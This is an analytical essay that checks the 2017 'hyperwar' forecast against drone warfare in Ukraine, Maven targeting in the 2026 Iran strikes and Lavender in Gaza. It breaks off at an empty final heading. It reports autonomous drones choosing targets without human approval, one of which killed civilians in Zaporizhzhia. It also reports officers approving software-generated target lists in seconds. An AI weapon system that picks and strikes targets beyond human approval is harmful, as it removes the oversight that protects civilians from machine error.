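# The 2017 "hyperwar" forecast of John Allen and Amir Husain, checked against later wars

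## What did Allen and Husain predict in 2017?

Hyperwar is war in which machines make almost all of the decisions, faster than people can. John R. Allen, a retired general of the US Marine Corps, and Amir Husain, an entrepreneur in artificial intelligence (AI), gave the word this meaning in "On Hyperwar", an article in the July 2017 issue of *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute. They considered the coming change as important as the arrival of cavalry, the rifled musket and the Blitzkrieg, and they urged the United States to invest in it before its rivals did. Allen later wrote about how governments should restrain military AI. Since 2017, Russia and Ukraine have used drones in a long war, and armed forces have brought AI into headquarters, ships and computer networks, so there is now enough evidence to check the forecast.

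### The authors and their company

Allen served in the military for nearly 38 years. He commanded NATO's force in Afghanistan from 2011 to 2013 and was later President Obama's envoy to the coalition against Islamic State. Husain founded and ran SparkCognition, a machine-learning company in Austin, Texas. Allen joined the company's board on 21 June 2016 (SparkCognition, 2016), while he was a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

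SparkCognition stood to gain if readers believed the article. Boeing (2017) announced an investment in the company on 26 June 2017, days before the article came out, and listed defence among the industries it served. Two of SparkCognition's three products defended against cyberattacks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Boeing joins $32.5M funding of AI startup SparkCognition* (2017), and in the article's second scene an AI cyber defence saves the ship. In August the company hired a general manager for defence and national security, as CNAS's *SparkCognition Adds Former U.S. Defense Department Chief of Staff, Wendy R. Anderson* (2017) noted. By the time of an announcement from SparkCognition (2019), Husain was calling hyperwar "our concept" and the company was expanding its military business.

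The notes at the end of the article disclose Allen's and Husain's positions in the company. Their interest in the company does not make the forecast wrong, but it is a reason to expect them to overestimate how soon AI would arrive and how much it would matter. This concern applies most to their call for investment.

It would be too quick, though, to write the whole idea off as a sales pitch, because people with no stake in the company were thinking along similar lines. CNAS (2017), the Center for a New American Security in Washington, found that some Chinese military thinkers expected a battlefield "singularity", a point past which human thought can no longer keep up with the fighting. Scharre (2018), an analyst at the same think tank, collected remarks by Pentagon leaders, among them a question that Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked in May 2016: how would the United States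 respond if its rivals built "Terminators" that decided faster, even if they decided badly? (Work did join SparkCognition's advisory board, but three years later.)

### The argument

Allen and Husain based their definition on the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of combat by the US Air Force pilot and strategist John Boyd. A fighter pilot sees the opponent, uses his training to interpret what he sees, chooses a move, carries it out, and then looks again at the changed situation. The pilot who completes this loop faster gains a growing advantage, because the slower one keeps reacting to a situation that has already passed. Soldiers later applied the model to whole armies.

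Allen and Husain define hyperwar as conflict in which human decision making is "almost entirely absent" from the loop, so that each cycle becomes nearly instantaneous. People still give broad instructions, but machines make the plan, carry it out and adapt it during the fighting, taking thousands of separate decisions without further human input.

In standard usage, a person is in the loop if they must approve each attack, on the loop if they can watch and stop it, and out of the loop if they take no part once the system is launched. Hyperwar in the strict sense is war with people mostly out of the loop.

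Allen and Husain's case for expecting such a war starts with human limits. People decide slowly, can attend to few things at once, and need rest. Allen and Husain cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on tired judges who fall back on instinct and make mistakes. Software does not tire, and anyone who has one copy can run a thousand more on cheap hardware. They conclude that an army could make an effectively unlimited number of decisions, from the single engagement up to strategy. This does not establish that each decision would be good, and they say little about machine error.

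Allen and Husain also draw on an old principle of war, that a force need not be larger than its enemy overall, only stronger at the place and time that matter. Finding that place takes a great deal of calculation about where and how quickly the enemy can reinforce, what to do if he does, and which targets to hit and from where. If machines do the calculating, many sensors and weapons can gather, strike and scatter before the enemy responds. A small force that repeats this often enough can defeat a much larger one piece by piece.

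Machines would also need less support than soldiers. A robot needs no food or clothing, and no medical team has to risk a rescue when it is lost. Allen and Husain think autonomous aircraft would mainly need energy and ammunition, so a larger share of the force could fight instead of providing support. They leave out spare parts, repair, transport and replacement machines, which could matter a lot if an army loses drones by the thousand.

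The last step in Allen and Husain's argument concerns training. A soldier takes years to train, and those skills are lost when the soldier dies. A trained neural network's skill is stored in a file, which an air force could load into every aircraft it owns. By swapping the file, it could turn an aircraft that specialises in attacking air defences into one that specialises in shooting down fighters. Allen and Husain point to reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, often in simulation. Software trained this way had recently beaten the best human players of the board game Go.

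Allen and Husain predicted that swarms of armed drones would be the "foot soldiers" of future war. The drones, some no bigger than a hobbyist's quadcopter, would weave through forests, coordinate with one another and make up for losses in the swarm. They contrast these with the remotely piloted drones of 2017, which suffered from signal delay, jamming and stress on the pilots. Commanders would draw on sensors across a whole theatre of war and have the data analysed almost at once.

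### Two ships

Two pieces of fiction frame the argument. The first takes place on 2 January 2018 aboard a US guided-missile destroyer. An unnoticed cyberattack corrupts the ship's sensors and locks the crew out of its defences. A swarm of autonomous weapons then attacks in waves, reacting to one another and to the ship. The sailors cannot respond in the seconds they have. The battle ends within minutes, and the wounded captain orders his crew to abandon ship.

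On 28 May 2027 the USS *Infinity* faces a similar attack. This time an AI cyber defence blocks the intrusion within microseconds, infers that a physical attack will follow and alerts the fleet. Within ten seconds the ship automatically sounds general quarters. The captain puts on an augmented-reality headset, checks his weapons and launches the "antiswarm batteries" with a hand gesture. They fill the sky with autonomous interceptors. Several enemy weapons still get through and kill some of the crew, but the ship survives.

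In Allen and Husain's 2027 scenario, the captain releases the batteries and his weapons officer releases the close-in guns, but neither picks individual targets. The captain approves the battle as a whole, which puts him somewhere between being in the loop and out of it. Allen and Husain plainly regard this human involvement as a weakness, since the captain reflects afterwards that nearly every step requiring a human had put the ship at risk. But a person still starts the shooting, so a fair test of the forecast should not demand more automation than that.

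### An older word, and its reception

The term "hyperwar" predates Allen and Husain. They write that in the Second World War it referred to the conflict's global reach and many simultaneous theatres. A closer precedent appears in *Battlefield of the Future* (Schneider and Grinter, 1998), where Colonel Richard Szafranski of the US Air Force examined the theory of "parallel war". Its supporters held that aircraft should strike all of an enemy state's vital points at once, from its leaders to its transport, instead of fighting inwards from the front line. Hyperwar resulted when the strikes came simultaneously or at great speed. People planned these attacks, and air power made them fast.

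Szafranski was sceptical, and some of his objections also apply to the 2017 version. He argued that the opening strikes of the 1991 Gulf War were not truly simultaneous, because the attackers had to deal with Iraq's air defences first. He also argued that an enemy under attack adapts by dispersing and hiding what matters, and that a paralysed enemy has not necessarily surrendered. *Proceedings*, which published "On Hyperwar" 22 years later, ran an edited version of his chapter in August 1995.

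The new meaning caught on quickly, though at first largely among people close to Allen and Husain. In November 2017 Allen sent NATO's secretary-general the results of a project he had led for GLOBSEC, a Slovak think tank. The final report, *One Alliance* (Lindley-French, Brzezinski and colleagues, 2017), proposed a "Hyper War Centre of Excellence" to bring together NATO's work on AI and cyber defence. That month Allen also co-wrote a paper with the report's lead writer, the British academic Julian Lindley-French, and two other senior commanders. According to Lindley-French (2017) in *Future War NATO?*, the paper reuses the two-scene device. In one scene Russia defeats a NATO naval force off Norway in 2025, and in the other the force defends itself because the allies invested in time. A witness recommended the paper to Canada's parliamentary defence committee the week it appeared, according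 to the record at openparliament.ca.

In early 2018, the trade publication MeriTalk (2018) reported that speakers at a military technology conference in San Diego agreed that hyperwar was likely. The speakers it quoted were Husain and August Cole, whose novel *Ghost Fleet* Allen and Husain had praised in their article, so their agreement is weak evidence that the forecast was right.

Others were more reserved. General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in the month the article appeared that he wanted to keep people in the decision to take lethal action, in a remark collected by Scharre. Scharre later credited Allen and Husain with the term "hyperwar" in an extract from his book *Four Battlegrounds*. He took the danger seriously, but expected any loss of human control to come in small steps over decades and thought it unlikely in the near or medium term. His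 view is a useful rival forecast because he shared their premise but disagreed about the pace.

### What the authors added afterwards

Husain described limits on automation in an August 2017 interview, whose transcript C4ISRNET published. Most importantly, he thought that a person might have to approve each shot "for the foreseeable future", "particularly" in low-intensity conflict and open peacetime. Flying aircraft, scouting and interpreting sensor data would become automatic sooner. People would still decide whether to start a war. He warned that reducing human control too far too soon would put safety and transparency at risk, while keeping too much would leave an army vulnerable to a faster enemy.

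If "foreseeable future" is read broadly, this reservation withdraws a fair amount of the forecast. But the word "particularly" points to small wars and peacetime patrols, while the article is about an all-out fight against a capable enemy. The forecast is boldest about that kind of fight, and the reservation applies least to it, so a large war between well-armed states is the right test. On one point, Husain was less cautious in the same interview than in the article. The article describes the shift as "coming soon", but a month later he said that hyperwar "is here".

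Allen and Husain's 2018 sequel, *AI Will Change the Balance of Power*, also appeared in *Proceedings* and deals mostly with geopolitics. They expected autonomous weapons to let small, rich states act like large ones and to give insurgents new means of attack. They wrote that major powers could revive old equipment, as China was doing by turning jets designed in the 1950s and 1960s into drones. They thought more precise weapons should kill fewer civilians, but worried that leaders who risk only machines would find it easier to start wars.

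The sequel also loosened the definition. Hyperwar, they now wrote, "is not defined by autonomous weapons alone"; its speed comes in almost equal parts from AI that analyses intelligence and AI that supports commanders' decisions. In a 2021 talk, Allen defined it even more loosely as the acceleration of conflict through advancing technology, according to a summary by NSI, a research company that works for the US military. By that definition, hyperwar is almost certain to arrive, because new technology has been speeding up war since at least the telegraph. Yet Husain and Allen kept the strict definition, nearly word for word, in their later book *Hyperwar*, which SparkCognition's own press published. Only the strict definition is worth testing, because it could turn out to be false.

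### Eight claims and how to score them

The article's argument breaks down into eight claims.

| | Claim | What Allen and Husain describe | What would count in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People nearly vanish from the decision loop | People set broad goals; machines plan, execute and adapt | Weapons in regular wartime use that select and attack targets without approval for each one |
| 2 | Tactical decisions take fractions of a second | The time from decision to action collapses in battle | Machine-speed cycles in ordinary combat, beyond last-ditch defence against missiles |
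| 3 | Autonomous swarms do the fighting | Drones coordinate, share the work and adjust to losses | Drones that respond to one another in combat and carry a large share of it |
| 4 | Logistics become simpler | Machines need little besides energy and ammunition | Less supply and fewer support staff for the same fighting power |
| 5 | Skill is copied as software | One trained network passes to any number of machines | Forces that spread combat skill by updating software and need less human training as a result |
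| 6 | Cyber and swarm attacks are combined at machine speed | An intrusion blinds the target moments before the swarm arrives | An actual attack in which software coordinates both parts |
| 7 | Commanders get a near-instant picture of the whole theatre | AI analyses data from every available sensor almost at once | Commanders who fight with such a picture, without serious gaps or delays |
| 8 | The more autonomous side wins decisively | Superior speed and coordination consistently dominate the enemy | A campaign whose outcome clearly follows from a lead in autonomy |

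These predictions are hard to score because Allen and Husain attach no probabilities to them, so it is unclear how much a miss should count against them. They also hedge with phrases such as "almost entirely" and "the vast majority". Their only dates are in the fiction. The scene in which a destroyer sinks on 2 January 2018, six months after publication, is a warning about being unprepared and shouldn't be scored as a forecast. The 2027 date deserves more weight. They make the captain of the *Infinity* the first American commander to fight in a hyperwar, which suggests that they had roughly a ten-year horizon in mind when they wrote "coming soon". By December 2026 nearly all of that time has passed.

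In 2017 the Phalanx, the rapid-fire gun that defends US warships and appears in the second scene, could already find and shoot at incoming missiles automatically, so more systems of that sort in 2026 would not show that the forecast came true. Claim 3 needs similar care, because many drones launched together are easily mistaken for a swarm. Scharre reserves the word for drones that change their behaviour in response to one another, and says most mass drone attacks do not meet that test. Allen and Husain describe their swarms in the same way, so it is fair to judge their forecast by this stricter meaning.

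Each claim receives one of four verdicts. It is *borne out* if armed forces routinely do what the article describes in real operations; a trial or a single attack is not enough. It is *partly borne out* if a substantial part has come true but the rest has not, for instance if software flies the last stretch of an attack after a person has chosen the target. It is *not borne out so far* if events up to December 2026 show little of the change or point the other way. Allen and Husain set no deadline, so a claim that has not come true by then could still do so later. A claim is *too vague to score* if its supporters and critics could both cite the same war as confirmation.

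## Has AI taken over the fighting in Ukraine?

Drones now cause most of the casualties in Ukraine, but people still choose nearly all of the targets. The forecast should be judged on large wars like this one, which Russia widened in 2022, and both sides have strong reasons to automate. Kirichenko (2025), an analyst writing for the US Army War College, attributed 70–80% of battlefield casualties to drones. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told Gardels in *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here* that Ukrainian drone units caused 96% of Russian casualties in March 2026. Schmidt has founded companies that develop drones for Ukraine, so he is not a neutral source. Both figures measure the use of drones, which mostly have pilots, so they are weak evidence about the use of AI.

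### How software finishes an attack

Terminal guidance, software that steers a drone through the last stretch to its target, is the most widespread form of autonomy. An FPV (first-person view) drone is a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies over a radio link, using the view from its camera. The pilot finds a target, such as a truck, and marks it on the screen. A chip on the drone then tracks the target in the video and keeps steering toward it, even if the radio link fails. The link often fails during this final approach because jammers protect the target and because hills and trees block the signal as the drone descends.

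The software can be very simple. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes the software on the Molniya, a Russian attack drone made of foam and plywood that at first cost about $300. The software cannot tell a tank from a tractor. Once the operator has locked on, it follows an object that moves and stands out from its background.

Other systems recognise types of target. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that Ukrainian recognition software had increased its range from 300 metres to about a kilometre in combat. In October 2026 Kuzakov and Martyshchenko of Radio Svoboda quoted praise for software that marks a target a kilometre away that the pilot may not have seen. The pilot of such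 a drone is still in the loop, but increasingly accepts the software's suggestions instead of finding targets.

Terminal guidance seems to make FPV drones much more accurate. Kirichenko reports that it raised the hit rate of Ukrainian drones from 30–50% to around 80%. CSIS gives a similar rate with guidance, 70–80%, but a much lower rate without it, 10–20%. The CSIS figures rest on interviews with Ukrainian officers, officials and manufacturers, who have reasons to praise the technology, and neither source's figures come from a controlled trial. CSIS also counts a strike within a "reasonable radius" as good enough. Still, its figures are consistent with each other. A hit rate of 10–20% means five to ten drones per hit, and CSIS was told that units had gone from using eight or nine drones per target to one or two.

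Neither army appears to publish the current share of its drones that carry AI software. According to CSIS, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI in 2024, equal to about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. The share has almost certainly risen a lot since then. Kirichenko quotes the head of a Ukrainian non-profit who said that basic AI targeting could be added for about $25 a drone. Bondar found that every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya drone now has basic AI as standard, and Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one model, the Molniya-2, in September 2025 alone.

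### When the machine chooses the target

In all of this, a person still chooses the target. As late as August 2026, Meduza (2026), a Russian news site in exile, wrote that armies had used machine vision at scale only to lock on to a target after an operator had chosen it. There are exceptions, and they have become more serious.

The best-documented case took place in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station and killed three civilians. Meduza summarises a *New York Times* investigation based on Ukrainian officials and experts who examined the wreckage. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, and it had no antenna for contacting an operator. It carried an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its memory was unencrypted, so the experts could read the terrain images it used to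 navigate and the code listing the types of objects it was trained to attack.

They concluded that an operator had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, where the software was to pick a final target such as a propane tank. It failed to get around a building on the way, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The crash was a clear case of machine error. The evidence comes mainly from one side of the war, but the reporters saw the hardware in two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed its identity from their photographs. A person chose the place, but the software was to choose the final target without human approval. That gives a machine less freedom than letting it search anywhere for targets, but it still counts as a machine choosing.

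Bondar thinks Russia had probably crossed this line earlier with the V2U, another small attack drone. Ukrainian technicians who took apart captured V2Us found a computer able to run AI but none of the parts an operator would need to control the drone. By late November 2026, Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026) ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons") was citing Ukrainian intelligence reports of drones and cruise missiles that search for and choose their own targets.

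Ukraine is doing the same. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as defence minister, told the *New York Times* in July 2026 that Ukraine had tested, in strikes on occupied Crimea, a drone that chooses its own targets and has no radio link (*Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). The drone was not in mass production. The head of the drone company Aero Center said in June 2026 that ten quadcopters in a "Terminator" mode had killed "a couple" of Russian soldiers and destroyed a truck in a one-off test in 2024, according to Particle.news' *Ukrainian Maker Says Fully Autonomous Drones Killed Soldiers in 2024 Test*. *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (Varenikova, 2026) reported that AI-driven air defences, whose targets are machines rather than people, had brought down dozens of Russian drones, a small number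 in this war.

Can Kasapoğlu, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, discussed the forecast by name in *Hyperwar, artificial intelligence, and Homo sapiens* (2025) and called Ukraine a laboratory for possible elements of hyperwar. He pointed to software that recognises objects in satellite images, neural networks that search social media for Russian units, and drone software that Ukrainian firms retrain on data from the front. Yet he judged that drone warfare had produced "a new warrior class" of highly lethal drone operators and had not led to autonomous killer robots. The autonomous weapons of 2026 are an exception to that judgement, but people still do most of the fighting.

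### Two answers to jamming

Allen and Husain were right that jamming would be a great weakness of remotely piloted drones. They expected autonomy to solve this, and terminal guidance partly does. But both armies also found a solution that needs no AI, a drone that unwinds a thin fibre-optic cable as it flies. The cable carries video to the pilot and commands back to the drone, so there is no radio signal to jam. CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* put the reach of such drones at up to 10 km in 2025.

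The pilot of a fibre-optic drone keeps full control until impact, so jamming does not always lead armies to hand control to software. Close to the front, they can solve the problem with a cable and a good pilot. But Bondar notes that the cable adds weight, which leaves less room for explosives and shortens the flight, whereas the Molniya's software gives similar protection without these drawbacks. The later Molniya-2 can fly up to 80 km, and the V2U about 40–60 km, well beyond the range CSIS gives for cable. This probably helps explain why the Russian drones suspected of choosing their own targets are of these longer-range types.

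### Small swarms

The clearest case of a swarm in combat is much more modest than the ones Allen and Husain imagined. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer in more than a hundred operations, usually with three drones and sometimes with as many as eight. People chose the area and gave the order to attack. The reconnaissance drone then planned a route, and the drones carrying bombs determined which would drop first and when.

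These drones responded to one another, so they meet Scharre's stricter definition of a swarm. But they controlled only the timing and order of attacks that people had already approved, and a hundred operations is very few in a war that uses millions of drones. In its study of Ukraine, CSIS had described swarming as still at the stage of small experiments.

Bondar reports that Russian V2U drones fly in groups and seem to use visual markings to coordinate. That would help them get around jamming, but it is far from the constant exchange of data in the 2017 article. In 2021, the Russian company Kronshtadt promised something closer to what the article described, a large combat drone commanding up to ten small ones, which would swap tasks and replace a lost leader in flight. Bondar found no evidence that anyone had used this system, and the Ukrainian soldiers her institute spoke to had not seen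 it. Since Russia readily sends half-finished weapons to the front, she takes the system's absence as a strong sign that it never got past the concept stage.

### Supply lines and crews

The forecast that machines would simplify logistics has proved largely wrong, though not entirely. If terminal guidance lets one or two drones do the work of eight or nine, an army needs to build and carry fewer of them for each target. Ground robots also take over some of the most dangerous journeys. As Allen and Husain said, nobody has to rescue a robot that is hit on the way to a trench.

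Robots have also fought on the ground. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi north of Kharkiv, Ukraine attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground vehicles and FPV drones but no infantry. Some of the vehicles cleared mines and others fired machine guns. The Khartiia Brigade, which took part, called it the first documented ground assault by machines alone. CSIS points out that people steered the robots remotely, so the assault was not autonomous. Nearly two years later, YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026) reported Fedorov's new goal of taking a Russian position without infantry within a year. That goal suggests that robots had not yet taken over the ordinary work of infantry.

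The drones and robots depend on many people. Kirichenko cites the military analyst Michael Kofman, who points out that someone has to repair, maintain and redeploy them when they break down. Factories also have to replace them, and two million drones a year is about 5,500 a day. According to Bondar, Russia expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030, counting both civilian and military work. Russia's drones also depend on foreign electronics. More than half of the AI-related components that Ukraine recovered from them came from companies headquartered in the United States.

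Drones also make it harder to supply troops, because they watch the roads so closely that trucks have become easy targets. CSIS reports that Russian troops have gone back to using donkeys and horses to carry supplies, while Ukrainians have used handcarts.

### Skill as software

Some combat skill now passes from drone to drone as software, much as Allen and Husain predicted. CSIS describes Ukrainian companies that sell small chips preloaded with the software, which units can fit to FPV drones, long-range drones or gun turrets on ground robots. The companies train small models on small datasets so that they can update the models quickly. Data is plentiful, and by the time Kirichenko wrote, OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit that collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had gathered two million hours of video.

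The software copies the last seconds of a skilled pilot's work, which has made that part of the job much easier to learn. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, according to CSIS. Training a drone pilot takes longer, because a pilot still has to understand the weather, take off and land in bad conditions, and find the enemy. Bondar considers Russia's private drone schools one of the main reasons it has been able to use new drones so quickly. Viktor Sakharchuk of Twist Robotics, a Ukrainian manufacturer, told Kirichenko that poorly trained do-it-yourself drone kits flooded the front in 2024 and soon failed.

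The copied skill also goes out of date as the enemy changes camouflage and decoys, so the models need new data. CSIS quotes an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute in London who put the learning cycle on this battlefield at six weeks. When Ukrainian crews want an FPV drone to do a new job, they more often change its parts than its neural network, for instance by adding a bomb release or a radio relay.

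Drones fall into enemy hands all the time, and the enemy can easily copy the skills of an AI pilot it captures. The article missed this when it said of an AI pilot sent to its destruction that "other than the hardware, nothing is lost". Ukrainian companies encrypt their software to prevent such copying. The unencrypted computer from Zaporizhzhia gave Ukraine a list of what the Russian drone was looking for.

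### Fast strikes in a slow war

CSIS reports that AI has helped some drone units in Ukraine cut the time from spotting a target to destroying it to just over 30 seconds, with a person overseeing the process. Allen and Husain's forecast implies that one side should have been able to use such speed to break through, but CSIS described a stalemate in 2025, and fighting was still going on in the autumn of 2026.

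Quick strikes mostly help the defender, who can dig in and stay still. The attacker has to cross open ground, where drones can see and hit moving troops. Fedorov's interview describes a "kill zone," wider than the roughly 18-mile range of ordinary artillery, where either army can kill anyone on foot or in a vehicle. Troops therefore advance in small groups, often on foot, which makes it very hard to gather a superior force at one point. Allen and Husain thought machines would make this easier. They may have been right about massing firepower, but an army also has to move soldiers into a gap in the enemy's line and keep them supplied there.

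Amos Fox, a retired US Army officer who writes on military theory, has used the term "obstructive warfare" in arguing that AI may make wars longer. Ukraine fits that argument well so far but doesn't prove it, because the war would probably have been long anyway. Both countries are large, have foreign suppliers and care a great deal about the outcome.

The best defense of Allen and Husain's claim that the *more* autonomous side would win is that Ukraine has not really tested it. Both sides have similar drones, often with the same commercial chips, and if both have fast OODA loops, their speed advantages can cancel out. Autonomy is also still spreading. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting altogether. Schmidt expects people to move from "in the loop"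 to "on the loop", partly because both armies now hunt drone operators.

This reply is an adequate defense of the claim, but it narrows its scope. If a technical lead lasts about six weeks before the enemy adapts, two capable opponents, the kind Allen and Husain were writing about, will rarely be far enough apart in technology for the claim to apply.

Ukraine's attempt to cut off Russian forces in Crimea is the strongest current candidate for a decisive drone campaign. The Institute for the Study of War judged in its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 16, 2026* (2026) that strikes on the peninsula's supply lines were probably wearing down Russia's already stretched air defences. In AP's *Ukraine's drone chief says push to cripple Russia in Crimea* (2026), Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, called the strikes only a first phase and said he could hit seven times as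 many military targets there if allied money came faster. If he is right, the main limit on the campaign is the supply of weapons, and faster decisions would do little to ease it.

### Verdicts on the five claims

| Claim | Verdict | What keeps it from scoring higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People nearly vanish from the decision loop | Partly borne out | Software often flies the last stretch, but weapons that choose their own targets are still rare or experimental |
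| 3. Autonomous swarms do the fighting | Not borne out so far | Drones do most of the killing, but true swarms are small and carry out a tiny share of attacks |
| 4. Logistics become simpler | Not borne out so far | Savings per target are outweighed by the crews, repairs, factories and imported parts that drones need |
| 5. Skill is copied as software | Partly borne out | Only a narrow part of the skill transfers, it dates quickly, and armies still train pilots in large numbers |
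| 8. The more autonomous side wins decisively | Not borne out so far | Neither side has held a clear lead in autonomy for long, and no campaign has turned on one |

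## Have command, naval combat and cyberattack reached machine speed?

Parts of command, naval combat and cyberattack have reached machine speed, but whole attacks rarely have. In headquarters, software now does in seconds or minutes work that used to take hours or days. People still approve the strikes, though sometimes so quickly that their approval may mean little. There is less evidence of machine-speed combat at sea, and no publicly known attack has combined an AI-run cyber intrusion with a drone swarm, as in the opening scene of the 2017 article.

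### Software in the headquarters

A decision-support system sorts intelligence, proposes targets or drafts plans for people who then decide. The main American one, the Maven Smart System, grew out of a project that the Pentagon started in 2017, the year of the forecast. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how it works. The system gathers data from many sources (179 in 2024 at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East) and puts them on one map. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around possible targets in live drone or satellite video. A user selects one, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result. Large language models let staff question the system in ordinary English.

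Much of the time Project Maven saves comes from reducing clerical work. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) found that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises, could match an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. C4ISRNET reported in 2024 that the corps could pass on a target in under a minute. Army leaders want units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. Twenty people sharing that work would have 72 seconds for each decision, and a commander working alone would have 3.6 seconds.

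The system's biggest test began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, putting the effort at nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, which is hard to reconcile with CSIS's tenfold figure. The number of strikes in a day also depends on how many aircraft and missiles a force has. The pace later dropped to 300–500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures in Al-Monitor (2026).

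Shyam Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir, Maven's main contractor. In another comparison, which Rudaw repeated, he said that preparing 1,000 targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003 and one person two weeks in 2026. Sankar was praising his own product. Even if he is right, two weeks is nowhere near an instantaneous cycle, though the saving in labour is huge.

The best example of machine speed in the Iran war is a system that warns pilots of threats but leaves them to decide how to respond. According to the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with getting threat warnings to cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes.

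### Does the person decide or only confirm?

Cooper said that people always make the final decision to attack, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. How much this protects anyone depends on what those people know, how long they have to decide and whether they could spot a mistake.

The most worrying accounts come from Israel's war in Gaza. Intelligence officers told +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, about Lavender, software that scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to 100 on how closely they resembled a known militant. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of their account, the list of potential targets reached 37,000 people at one point, although the army knew the system was only 90% accurate. Officers spent seconds on each name, mostly confirming that the target was a man. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still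 central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* gives the time as 20 seconds.

If the 90% accuracy figure held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target is male would catch few of those mistakes. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could approve the entire list in 26 eight-hour days. On this account, the officers were only confirming the software's choices.

The sources are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their account. The Conversation reported the Israeli army's reply that its analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of targets. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the two accounts are partly compatible, since in both the software is used first. They differ on how much checking follows. Both could be true, because the army described what analysts are supposed to do, while the officers described what they did.

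In Iran, the worst known failure came on the first day, when a strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab. Counts of the dead range from 156 to more than 170, most of them children. Just Security traced the error to outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that still listed the building as military. The building had once belonged to a military base but was fenced off from it between 2013 and 2016, and the school had its own entrances and a painted sports field. Officers drew up coordinates without checking the data against recent images.

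It is unclear how much the software was to blame. Semafor's sources blamed people in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. CNN's sources said that officials bypassed the targeting platform's repeated warnings about outdated intelligence for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). But Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision; if so, that person did not catch the error.

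Minab is also evidence against claim 7, which forecast a near-instant picture of the whole theatre. Commanders could see new drone video within moments, but the same map carried a label about ten years out of date. Central Command, the Pentagon and Palantir have since made dozens of changes so that Maven flags such inconsistencies, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Maven still cannot correct the underlying databases.

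Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, argue that final approval comes too late, because by then software has ranked the targets and positioned the forces. They propose building the commander's intentions into the software from the start. Allen and Husain described a similar arrangement, in which people set the goals and machines work out the rest.

### How much time does approval take?

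The kill chain runs from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. The times below are invented to compare a strike on a missile launcher 640 km away with a ship's defence against a missile about to hit it.

| Step (invented times) | Distant strike | Close defence |
|---|---|---|
| Find the target | 4 minutes | 2 seconds |
| Identify it | 3 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Approve the attack | 5 minutes | 15 seconds |
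| Fly to the target | 48 minutes | 10 seconds |
| **Total** | **60 minutes** | **30 seconds** |
| **Total without approval** | **55 minutes** | **15 seconds** |

Removing the human from the distant strike saves five minutes, or about 8%. Even if software also found and identified the launcher instantly, a missile travelling at 800 km an hour would still need 48 minutes to get there. On the ship, removing approval halves the total, and those 15 seconds could decide whether the crew survives. "Near-instantaneous" is therefore a fair description of close defence and a poor one of distant strikes. (A drone already circling over the target shortens the flight, which helps explain how some Ukrainian units got the whole process down to about half a minute.)

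Approval becomes a bigger obstacle when there are many targets. An officer who spends five minutes on each of 1,000 targets needs 83 hours. To hit them all in one day, a commander needs more reviewers or has to give each target less time. I expect the number of targets, more than the speed of any single strike, to strain human review in campaigns like the ones in Gaza and Iran.

### Speed without judgement

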